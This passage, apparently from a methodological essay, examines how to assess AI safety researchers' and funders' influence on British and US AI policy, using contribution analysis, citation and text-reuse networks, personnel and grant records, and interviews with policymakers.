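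In Britain, the strongest evidence is the taskforce's change of purpose. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the government promised £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt large AI models. ChatGPT and ministers' hopes for the economy are enough to explain that decision. They explain less well why the taskforce was working mainly on severe risks by September, or why it became the AI Safety Institute in November.

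In between, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the statement on extinction appeared a few days later. In June the government chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". His advisers later included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals.

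Hogarth's appointment could be evidence for the influence of either ideas or people. If the government chose him because it was already worried about AI risk, ideas had already influenced policy by June and he carried out a decision others had made. If it chose him for his business experience and contacts, he may have brought about the taskforce's change of purpose himself. Advice to the prime minister from May and June 2023 about who should run the taskforce, and why, would help to distinguish these explanations.

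Ministers' ambitions are only partly a rival cause. Sunak said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. He may have wanted to lead the world in something and picked safety because no other country had claimed it. But safety could attract an ambitious prime minister only if it already seemed important, and researchers had done much to make it seem so. His ambition and the researchers' warnings may both have been essential parts of one causal package.

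The American case looks different. Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes it in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. In his account, the White House first persuaded AI companies to accept voluntary testing of their models. The executive order followed in October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced an institute to design and run the tests, after Britain had announced its own.

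Reich doubts that the companies needed much persuading, since outside tests let them say they were not evaluating themselves and might protect them if something went wrong. He did not observe the negotiations directly, so this is an informed guess. It also explains why the companies agreed to the tests better than it explains what the tests covered. Security agencies had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the written commitments of July 2023 also mentioned models that could copy themselves, a danger that few people outside AI safety were discussing and that ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4. This is fairly good evidence that the field's ideas reached the White House, although the companies also employed safety researchers and may have suggested the wording themselves.

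Ton and colleagues point out that an evaluator can rule out any cause that came after the change it is supposed to explain. Christiano joined the US institute in April 2024, so his job there cannot have helped to create it. Buchanan's role did come before the executive order, since Reich calls him one of its chief architects. It is still unknown whether another adviser would have given safety testing less attention.

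Summit diplomacy explains the timing of the American announcement well. Harris was about to attend the Bletchley summit, and arriving without an institute would have left the lead to Britain. Congress never authorised or funded the institute, and Reich says it ran on spare money in the Commerce Department's budget. He believes he got his post partly because Stanford paid for him. This funding arrangement is consistent with an administration that made a promise for a summit before finding the money, but also with one that cared deeply about safety and expected nothing from Congress.

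If researchers influenced the British decision, and the British decision prompted the American one, then the researchers were also partly responsible for the effect of summit diplomacy. It is therefore reasonable to say that they influenced both institutes, especially what the institutes tested for. The claim that neither country would have created an institute without them is much weaker. ChatGPT, the companies' interests and the summit might together have produced similar bodies, perhaps with more attention to fraud and bias and less to models that copy themselves.

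### Self-assessment and missing failures

AI safety organisations also report their own results. GovAI's annual report for 2025, for example, lists jobs that its former fellows went on to. Under Mayne's method, these jobs are evidence for the middle of a chain from training to skills to a job to a better decision. The main rival explanation for the jobs is that GovAI selects talented people who would have found similar work anyway. To strengthen its claim, GovAI could find out what became of applicants it narrowly rejected. It could also ask alumni for specific decisions they changed, then check their answers with colleagues who have no tie to GovAI.

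Coefficient Giving's claim that it "jumpstarted" the field goes further, because it implies that the field would have started later or grown more slowly without its money. Grant records show that the money arrived early, but they can't show what other donors would have done, so the evidence for that implication is weak.

Organisations that depend on donations have a reason to overstate their influence, and interviewing people friendly to them does not remove the bias. Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, insists that a contribution claim should rest on a causal account and that stakeholders' opinions about who contributed are not central to it. Evaluators don't always follow this advice. Nielsen and Lemire report a suggestion that some published work is contribution analysis only in name, and they propose quality standards that would require evaluators to examine rival explanations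 openly and justify their choice of which causal links to test.

Decision-makers and outsiders may also have reasons to hide influence. Drawing on five evaluations of advocacy, Hopkins notes in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders when they explain a change. The outsiders may keep quiet too. A think tank that boasts of writing a minister's policy may lose access to that minister, and RAND received a hostile letter from a senator over its role in the executive order. An official's failure to mention a think tank is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence.

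Unreported failures can also make useless campaigns look effective. Suppose an organisation campaigns for ten laws, each of which has an independent 10% chance of passing whatever the organisation does. There is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. An evaluator who studies only that law will find that the organisation published its papers, met the right officials and got the result it wanted. A record of all ten campaigns would show that it did no better than chance.

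Such a record would have to track failures for several years. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator. An evaluator writing in 2024 would have recorded a defeat, but by the end of 2025 might have credited the first campaign with helping to bring about the second bill. To test that claim, the evaluator would need to know whether the veto and the debate around it changed the later bill, or whether Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 had it come first.

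## Citation networks

A citation network maps the references between documents. Ideally, it traces an idea from the paper that proposed it, through the reports that repeated it, to the government document that adopted it. Investigators can check these references without relying on an official's memory or a think tank's account of its own success.

### Building the graph

The analyst begins with seed texts, such as the papers that named a compute threshold, and searches for policy documents that cite them, then for documents that cite those, and so on. The result is a directed graph in which each document is a point and each citation is an arrow. The arrows run from the cited document to the citing one because an idea would travel in that direction.

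The choice of seeds limits which sources of influence the graph can show. If all the seeds come from AI safety researchers, every path will start with them, even if officials got the idea from an AI company. A fairer search includes seeds from other possible sources of the idea, or starts with the policy document and works backwards through its references.

The United Nations University's *Following research into the halls of power* describes how the university traced its own research in this way. Policy documents often cite each other in loops, so the search had to keep a list of documents it had already followed to avoid running forever. Including documents just one step beyond those that cited the university directly made the total many times larger.

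Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of the scientific papers published since 2015, yet 93.3% of papers were connected to those organisations' documents through a chain of citations. A long chain is therefore almost no evidence of influence.

Main path analysis finds the links that lie on the most routes through a citation network. Suppose a think tank's report cites two papers, an intergovernmental report cites the think tank's report, and two ministries cite the intergovernmental report. The first ministry also cites one of the papers directly. Of the five routes from a paper to a ministry, four include the link between the two reports, so that link is on the main path. But the first ministry may have learned everything from the paper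 and cited the intergovernmental report only because readers would expect it. *Tracing policy diffusion* (2023), which applies the method to policy documents, notes that researchers have mostly used it to study science and technology.

An analyst can also look for clusters, groups of documents that cite each other more than they cite anything else. Asatani and colleagues used clustering to sort 230,737 papers into 23 fields. In AI policy, clustering might separate work on catastrophic risk from work on discrimination. A report that cites both clusters could show when a specialist idea reached a wider audience.

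### Overton and AGORA

Overton, the largest index of this kind, extracts references from policy documents and matches them to research papers and other policy documents. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026), a presentation by Overton staff, puts the index at over 21 million documents from 193 countries. Overton counts think tank reports as policy documents, so a paper can collect many "policy citations" without any government citing it.

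*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found research references in only 7.7% of about 17.5 million policy documents. The rate was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments. Think tank documents are more than six times as likely as government ones to cite any research, so a simple count of citing documents will favour papers that think tanks tend to cite. Analysts should report separate counts for each type of organisation.

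Some references are also missing because Overton didn't detect them. It identifies research by matching references to Crossref, a registry of permanent identifiers called DOIs, so it tends to miss work without one. This matters for AI safety because some influential arguments first appeared in forum posts or in reports on an organisation's website. Even when research has a DOI, Overton acknowledges on its blog that a policy document may instead cite a blog post or news story about it. Overton also works best on Western reference styles, and two-thirds of its documents are in English.

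AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, collects AI laws. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory runs it, so CSET keeps records of policy it may have influenced. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* says AGORA aims to include all federal AI laws and regulations, enacted or proposed, since 2020, along with executive orders, but collects state and foreign documents only ad hoc. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that its roughly 1,000 documents are mostly American proposals and shouldn't be taken to represent the whole world.

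AGORA provides texts to search but no ready-made citation graph, and it leaves out some passages where a source might appear. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that screeners exclude a bill if it mentions AI only in its findings or other background language. Annotators then assign themes to the remaining documents using only the operative text, the part with practical effect. This is sensible for finding out what the law requires, but someone tracing influence would also want the background passages, because lawmakers give their reasons there.

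### What AI policy documents cite

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study the research cited in AI policy documents. They found that the number of these documents had risen substantially since 2018, and that the cited research came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Policymakers may trust those journals more, but Overton can also match papers from them especially easily.

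Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They distinguished direct influence, where a policy document cites an article, from indirect influence through other documents. Indirect influence was important, with intergovernmental organisations as the main intermediaries. American research supported policymaking at home and abroad, while research from EU countries mainly served the EU and intergovernmental organisations. The documents average about 160 links each, which suggests that long reports with many references dominate the results and that a two-page order would barely affect them, even if it changed what companies had to do.

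In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) read 1,539 pages of official advice to schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico and matched 5,351 references to 328 sources. Two-thirds of the sources appeared in only one jurisdiction's guidance, but 28 of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes model guidance, and 29 cited the main federal law on student privacy.

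The documents also cited other states 61 times. Memon and colleagues classified 53 of these as mere references, such as footnotes or entries in a list of resources. A state acknowledged taking something specific in only eight, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. Counting all 61 citations as influence would give almost eight times as many cases as the states acknowledged. The true number could be higher than eight, because states may copy without saying so.

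Early publication only partly explains which states were cited most. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington were among the first states to publish and among the most cited. California published a month after Oregon, but only four states cited it.

### What a citation can mean

A citation matters most for influence when the drafter read the source and wrote something different as a result. But a drafter may also cite a source to attack it, to make a decision already taken look well founded, or as a courtesy to a partner organisation or a senior colleague. In a citation network, Senator Cruz's hostile letter to RAND would add an arrow from RAND to the Senate, and a program that only counted arrows would record it as a success for RAND.

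The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a list of institutions that cite its work on AI. One entry is a European Commission web portal that records the OECD's 2024 update to its AI recommendation. That shows the Commission's staff knew about the update, but not that they did anything differently. The EU AI Act is much better evidence of influence because its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The passage explaining the definition credits international organisations without naming the OECD, so a search for citations could find the portal but miss the Act.

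### Text reuse

Researchers can look for copied wording when there is no citation. Political scientists studying American state laws collect model bills written by interest groups, then use software to search large collections of legislation for matching text, as *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes. A common method breaks each document into overlapping phrases of, say, ten words and counts how many phrases two documents share.

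Memon and colleagues compared state guidance with TeachAI's and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. The total can exaggerate the amount of copying, since a single copied passage of 1,000 words contains 991 overlapping ten-word phrases. Small edits can hide copying, since changing the tenth word of a 20-word sentence removes ten of its eleven matches. The researchers therefore also used a language model to compare the meaning of sentences, and identified 88 nearly identical ones.

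Shared wording can also have more than one possible source. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) looks at state laws on insurance for remote medical appointments. The American Telemedicine Association and the American Medical Association both circulated model laws that used the same wording to limit what patients pay. A state that used this wording probably didn't invent it, but we can't tell from the text alone which association it came from.

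Comparing meaning instead of exact words finds more possible connections, but the results depend on the measure. *Policy Impact Evaluation of Academic Papers Using Text Association Analysis* (Jin and Yan, 2025) compared AI papers with policy texts from 2010 to 2024 by explicit mentions, topic and individual sentences. Only a few papers scored highly overall, and a paper's influence varied significantly with the standard used.

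### Tracing "frontier AI"

The phrase "frontier AI" makes a useful small example. The analyst searches for variants such as "frontier model" and discards false matches, such as the American supercomputer called Frontier. The next step is to record the date of each early use and what the writer meant by it:

| Date | Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic's statement of its views on safety | "frontier" AI systems | The most advanced systems |
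| Early July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | frontier AI | Highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety |
| Late July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, founded by four AI companies | frontier models | Models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can do many tasks |
| Autumn 2023 | British papers for the Bletchley summit | frontier AI | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and can do many tasks |
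| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | dual-use foundation model | Models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | frontier model | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |

By September 2023, the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Anthropic had used similar language four months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the paper did not introduce the phrase, though the wording alone makes it a plausible source for the new name. The British definition is also closer to the companies' than to the paper's. The government and the companies both defined frontier models by comparison with existing ones and used the words "can perform a wide variety of tasks", whereas the paper's definition depended on danger. A search for ten-word matches would have missed this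 seven-word phrase.

Executive Order 14110 (2023) uses a different term with a similar meaning. In AGORA's copy, the definition of "dual-use foundation model" refers to serious risks to public safety, much as the paper's definition of "frontier AI" did. A search for only "frontier AI" would therefore find the British papers, which had changed the term's meaning, and miss the order. The resemblance doesn't prove that the order's drafters used the paper, since security officials could have arrived at a definition based on danger by themselves.

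These early uses are informative because few people used the term then. By the time it appeared in the title of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), it was too common to indicate any particular source.

### Laws and executive orders

The citation graph is least informative about laws and orders, which are the documents that matter most. They seldom cite research, because their authority comes from the constitution and from other laws. The opening sections and definitions of Executive Order 14110 refer to statutes, earlier orders and a risk management framework from the government's standards agency, but not to any research papers. According to AGORA, its unofficial copies may leave out footnotes, so anyone looking for references should check the official text.

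The same pattern appears across Overton, where Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research and more likely to cite other policy documents. Murat and colleagues suggest that governments may consult research without citing it, or may use less of it. These possibilities have opposite implications for influence, and the citation data can't distinguish them.

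Missing citations can distort a citation graph as well as leave it incomplete. If a paper influenced both a think tank report and an executive order, but only the report cited it, the graph will link the paper only to the think tank. The think tank may then look like the paper's main audience when it was one of two.

Analysts can partly fill the gap with related documents, such as hearing testimony, consultation responses, impact assessments and earlier drafts. For example, Alstott's Senate testimony is a possible source for the order's threshold, but no document links the two. A draft from before the hearing that contained the figure would rule out the testimony, though Alstott could still have suggested the figure privately.

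### Separating the text from its author

Dates and wording can rule out some sources and reveal others that an investigator had not considered. They are much less useful for showing whether officials responded to the text or to its author. Asatani and colleagues came closest to testing this, in climate modelling. They matched each of 2,450 papers by the scientists whom intergovernmental organisations cite most with a paper on almost the same topic by somebody else. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the most-cited scientists' papers and 28.1% of the matched papers.

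The gap would suggest that who wrote a paper matters a great deal if the matched papers were equally good, but two papers on the same topic can differ in quality. Of the 258 leading scientists, 97 had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body on the climate, so some of them may have been citing their own work. The study originally called the 258 "policy-influential scientists". A later version, summarised by The Living Library, calls them "Highly IGO-Cited Scientists", which is a safer description of what the data measure.

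The result may also apply less to AI. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the cited scientists accounted for 30% of the cited papers, compared with 3.5% in data science and AI, where the leading authors had no clear network of collaborators. These figures cover only people cited by intergovernmental organisations, so they could omit an adviser who influenced a government through conversation. Citations can also reflect the research GovAI publishes but not the fellows it trains.

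Lists of contributors sometimes help separate the influence of texts from that of people. Of the 22 education documents that credited anyone, 21 cited a nonprofit but only seven named one among their contributors. This suggests that nonprofits influenced the guidance more through their publications than by taking part, unless they gave advice without being credited. Memon disclosed having served on Washington's advisory group and co-written its guidance, which other states then cited. Those citations can't show whether the idea in a borrowed passage came from Memon, another member or an earlier document.

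## Personnel and funding networks

Advice given in a meeting is not cited, but there is usually some record of the adviser's job and of the grants that paid for their earlier work. An analyst can use these records to map who was in a position to influence a decision. The map links people to organisations, including employers, funders and committees, and uses grants to link organisations to each other. Each link needs a type, such as "employed by" or "sat on the board of", a start date, an end date and a source.

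The analyst can then simplify the map by linking any two people who belonged to the same organisation at the same time. This gives large organisations too much weight. An office of three people produces three links and a think tank of 100 produces 4,950, although most of the 100 may barely know each other. The analyst can correct for this by giving links from larger organisations less weight, or by linking only people who worked on the same team.

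### Degree and betweenness centrality

Suppose Asha, Boris and Chen work at a think tank, Chen and Dana sit on a government committee, and Dana and Emil work in a senator's office. Two people are linked if they share one of these institutions. A person's degree is the number of people they are linked to, so Chen's degree is three. Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, as Chen does between Asha and Dana. If a pair has several equally short paths, the person gets credit for the fraction that run through them.

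| Person | Linked to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Boris, Chen | 2 | 0 |
| Boris | Asha, Chen | 2 | 0 |
| Chen | Asha, Boris, Dana | 3 | 4 |
| Dana | Chen, Emil | 2 | 3 |
| Emil | Dana | 1 | 0 |

Chen scores 4 because Asha and Boris can each reach Dana and Emil only through Chen. Dana has the same degree as Asha but a much higher betweenness, because she is the only connection between Emil and the other three. If the think tank's ideas reached the senator, they probably went through Dana.

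Betweenness is very sensitive to missing links. If Asha and Emil are old friends, adding that one link cuts Dana's betweenness from 3 to 0.5 and raises Asha's from 0 to 1.5. Friendships seldom appear in public records, so these scores are more useful for deciding whom to interview than for measuring influence. They also don't depend on what people said to each other, so Dana would score 3 even if she never mentioned the think tank's work to Emil.

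### Why undated links mislead

Suppose Dana and Emil worked together in a senator's office in 2019, Chen and Dana sat on a committee in 2021, and Asha and Chen worked at a think tank in 2023. If colleagues lose touch when they change jobs, an idea could have passed from Emil to Asha but not from Asha to Emil. Without the dates, both directions would look equally possible.

The same problem arises with Jason Matheny's career. These are the main dates for his jobs and for Open Philanthropy's grants to his employers:

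| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $55 million to launch CSET under Matheny |
| January 2021 | It recommends another $8 million for CSET |
| March 2021 | Matheny starts work at the White House |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy recommends another $38.9 million for CSET |
| June 2022 | Matheny leaves the White House, and later becomes president of RAND |
| April and May 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND $5.5 million for technology policy and $10 million for biosecurity |
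| October 2023 | It gives RAND another $10.5 million, and President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND came after Matheny had left the White House, so they can't have paid for anything he did there. A map without dates would still show a path from Open Philanthropy through RAND and Matheny to the White House. His White House work may even have influenced the funding, because Open Philanthropy justified the $5.5 million partly by its admiration for that work.

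The order of events can matter even within a month. Bordelon's Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), notes that RAND received the $5.5 million in the same month that Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. In an email of 19 April, Alstott said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. The new money probably didn't pay for a plan that was so far along, though RAND may have known the gift was coming.

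A person's past jobs can also be misleading evidence of whose interests they serve now. In a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department about its AI staff, Senator Ted Cruz described some officials as closely tied to the dominant AI companies and gave Paul Christiano's former job at OpenAI as an example (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021. He may still have had friends there, but his former job is weak evidence that he served the company's interests.

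Pirate Wires looked up 35 people who had worked on AI policy under Biden and found that most of those at the top had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. These later jobs can't have caused the officials' earlier decisions, although the hope of getting them might have. To argue that it did, an analyst would need evidence that the officials were already seeking the jobs when they made the decisions.

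### The hiring of Ben Buchanan

Ben Buchanan's connection to Matheny predates the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists him on CSET's founding team in 2019, when he already taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity. He was running CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI when Matheny hired him for the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request and published in April 2026.

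OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal government's personnel office, sets out the rules for these loans of staff. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and the guide recommends that whichever side benefits more should pay more. Borrowed staff must obey federal conflict-of-interest laws. A written agreement records the person's job, employer, pay and period of service, which is nearly all the information needed to map personnel networks. But agencies no longer have to send these agreements to the personnel office, so an outsider has to get them from each agency.

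In his letter, Cruz asked for the names of borrowed staff, their offices, their AI work and copies of their agreements. He argued that agencies had completed many tasks under the executive order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, so borrowed staff might have done much of the work. It was reasonable to ask, but existing employees could also have done the work. The letter also shows that AI safety donors were not the only ones using the programme. It cites reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded White House staff whose office worked on discrimination by algorithms.

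Because the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, taxpayers ultimately paid for his White House work. A map that recorded only his Georgetown salary would suggest that CSET's donors had paid for that work. Those donors paid for most of CSET's earlier work. The Examiner puts Open Philanthropy's support at $97 million from 2019 to 2021. The three grants in the table add up to $101.9 million, and CSET gives a total of more than $100 million.

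Buchanan replied that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the published records are consistent with this. They show that he was connected to CSET and had a chance to influence policy, but contain no evidence that a donor gave him instructions. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner also points out that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, and that Anthropic later supported the chip export restrictions Buchanan had worked on. The investment came before the restrictions, but Anthropic's statement of support came in 2025, more than two years after the government first announced them. The statement is therefore poor evidence that Buchanan promoted the restrictions on Anthropic's behalf. The restrictions also have another obvious explanation,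 since the first Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips made with American technology.

### Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in government offices and think tanks, and usually pays their salaries. Bordelon writes that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The same article reports that Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce.

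In 2023 the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI companies. These offices were good places from which to influence AI law, but the fellows' work varied. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mainly worked on a law about computer chips and research, and later got a permanent job with the committee. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had helped with the licensing plan.

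A later case looks more suggestive. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many people concerned about AI risk support limits on chip exports to China. But Banks had favoured a tougher policy on China for years, and his office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

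Horizon says that it has no policy agenda, that host offices decide what fellows do, and that it doesn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk. Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published criticism of the idea that AI could cause an apocalypse. If Horizon favoured people who agreed with its main funder, it doesn't seem to have done so strictly.

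### Selection effects

Even a mild preference for applicants who favour regulation could make a fellowship look influential. Suppose that half the people who might work on AI policy favour regulation, and that those in favour recommend a certain rule 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. Then 50% of the whole group would recommend it. If 80% of a programme's fellows favoured regulation before they joined, 74% of them would recommend the rule. That is 24 percentage points more than in the whole group, even if the fellowship changed nobody's mind.

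Open Philanthropy acknowledged this kind of selection when it funded CSET, saying that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible and was unusually attentive to risks from new technology. His views therefore helped cause the grant. The money did not need to change those views, but it may still have increased his influence by giving him a staff and an institution.

Governments also select people. Officials who already want to restrict chip exports will look for experts who can tell them how, and a senator interested in AI is more likely to want an AI fellow. Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators who helped Schumer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon began, so his interest in AI is more likely to have led to the fellow's arrival than to have resulted from it.

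Open Philanthropy's grants after Matheny left CSET offer a small clue about whether it was backing him or the institution. In 2019 it had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he departed. He went to the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.9 million grant, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes as support for CSET's work on security and AI. By then Open Philanthropy apparently valued CSET even without Matheny. But it also began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion once he had moved there, so it seems to have valued him as well.

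### Comparisons that would help

Comparing linked officials with similar officials who lack the link can reduce the selection problem. A study could compare Buchanan's advice with that of White House advisers who had the same expertise but came from universities without Open Philanthropy money. If they recommended the same chip controls, his connection to CSET probably made little difference to the policy. For congressional offices, fellows from TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also place technical experts there, would make a good comparison group, because the offices that host them have the same need for expertise but meet it through different organizations.

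Votes and drafts from before an appointment are also useful. Suppose offices with a Horizon fellow supported AI regulation in 40% of relevant votes before the fellow arrived and 60% afterwards. If similar offices without a fellow went from 40% to 55% over the same period, the fellows can account for at most 5 of the 20 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if senators ask for a fellow because they are about to take up the subject. Chance is also a problem with so few offices. If 15 offices each make one decision that is equally likely to go either way, the share in favour will typically vary by about 13 points.

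In Banks's case, the most informative document would be a draft of the chip bill from before the fellow joined. If it already had the main provisions, the fellow could have affected only the details. A draft in which those provisions first appear in the fellow's handwriting would be much better evidence of influence than a shared office.

As with GovAI's alumni, comparing Horizon's fellows with rejected applicants can show how the fellowship affects careers. If 60% of fellows work in AI policy three years later, and 40% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the programme's effect is closer to 20 percentage points than 60. This comparison doesn't measure whether the fellows influenced legislation.

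### The technology executives and the May 2026 order

Opponents of AI regulation also had a network, which was active in May 2026. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have let AI companies voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

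The best-documented intervention is by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays reports that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and said he would not oppose it. The night before the ceremony, he began to object that a voluntary review could become compulsory, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. Trump then told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, which was also one of Sacks's arguments.

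Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source with a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". This may explain why he was easy to persuade, but not why the White House was inviting executives to the signing on Wednesday. Something seems to have changed overnight, and the call from Sacks fits the timing well. Accounts of the call come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom wanted the order and may have preferred to blame an outsider.

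The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg influenced the cancellation is weaker. Axios reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk said he and Trump spoke only after Trump declined to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. If so, those conversations had no effect on the cancellation. Phone records could settle when they took place, but would not rule out indirect influence. Semafor reported that the executives' side had also appealed to sympathetic staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

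Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after it was shelved. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that the access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and two other senior officials. Sacks may be partly responsible for the shorter period, but companies had already been pushing for a 14-day period, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the order, also gained from the change.

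The case that Sacks's call was decisive rests on a known plan, a dated conversation and a sudden change that matches his argument. The same kind of evidence would support a claim about an AI safety adviser's influence, but the published records on Buchanan contain nothing like it. They establish his link to CSET more firmly than anonymous reports establish Sacks's call, but they don't show how any decision changed after his involvement. Critics who treat Buchanan's ties as proof that donors controlled policy would also have to treat Musk's and Zuckerberg's access to Trump as proof that they stopped the order, regardless of when their calls took place. Both men had a financial motive because they run companies that build AI models, but neither access nor motive shows that they affected the decision.

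Selection complicates both cases, because Matheny hired a colleague whose work he knew and Trump had chosen an adviser who shared his dislike of regulation. Job records would also have been misleading about Sacks, even with accurate dates. He had no official post as AI adviser in May, yet he attended the briefings, reached the president by phone and joined the meeting on 1 June that preceded Trump's approval. An analyst who removed him from the map when his job ended would have missed his involvement, and could have learned of it only from people who were involved themselves.

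## Interviews with policymakers

Interviewers can ask policymakers who spoke up in a meeting, which options officials dropped early, and what an official would have done without a particular adviser. Written records seldom show these things. Political scientists call this method elite interviewing. They choose interviewees for the positions they held and usually ask open questions.

A good example of a dropped option comes from the chip export controls of October 2022. The published rules show what the government chose. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan described a tougher alternative in which the United States would have claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology and blocked nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Instead it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

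Interviews can also explain why a plan is modest. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of a council that advises North Carolina on AI. One said the council had paced some commitments to what overstretched staff could manage. Gaikwad and colleagues also read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states and found that the documents rarely record such limits.

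An official who says what would have happened without an adviser is guessing. An interviewer learns more by asking about details that bear on the question, such as whether anyone else had made the same proposal, what the draft said the day before, and whom the official would have called next.

### Choosing people and ordering questions

Tansey (2007) argues in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* for choosing interviewees deliberately when studying how a decision was made. Suppose 60 officials worked on an order, and five of them attended the meeting that settled a disputed clause. A random sample of 12 officials would include one of the five on average, and would miss all five 31% of the time. Random samples are better for estimating what officials in general think.

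An interviewer can start with people named in the records and ask each who else was involved. But people tend to recommend their friends, so it helps to start with people from several groups, including the losing side. A lobbyist who fought the clause may remember an adviser whom the winners have forgotten. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, recommend choosing both interviewees and questions to suit the kind of process tracing involved. For example, an investigator testing a theory needs to ask about each step the theory predicts.

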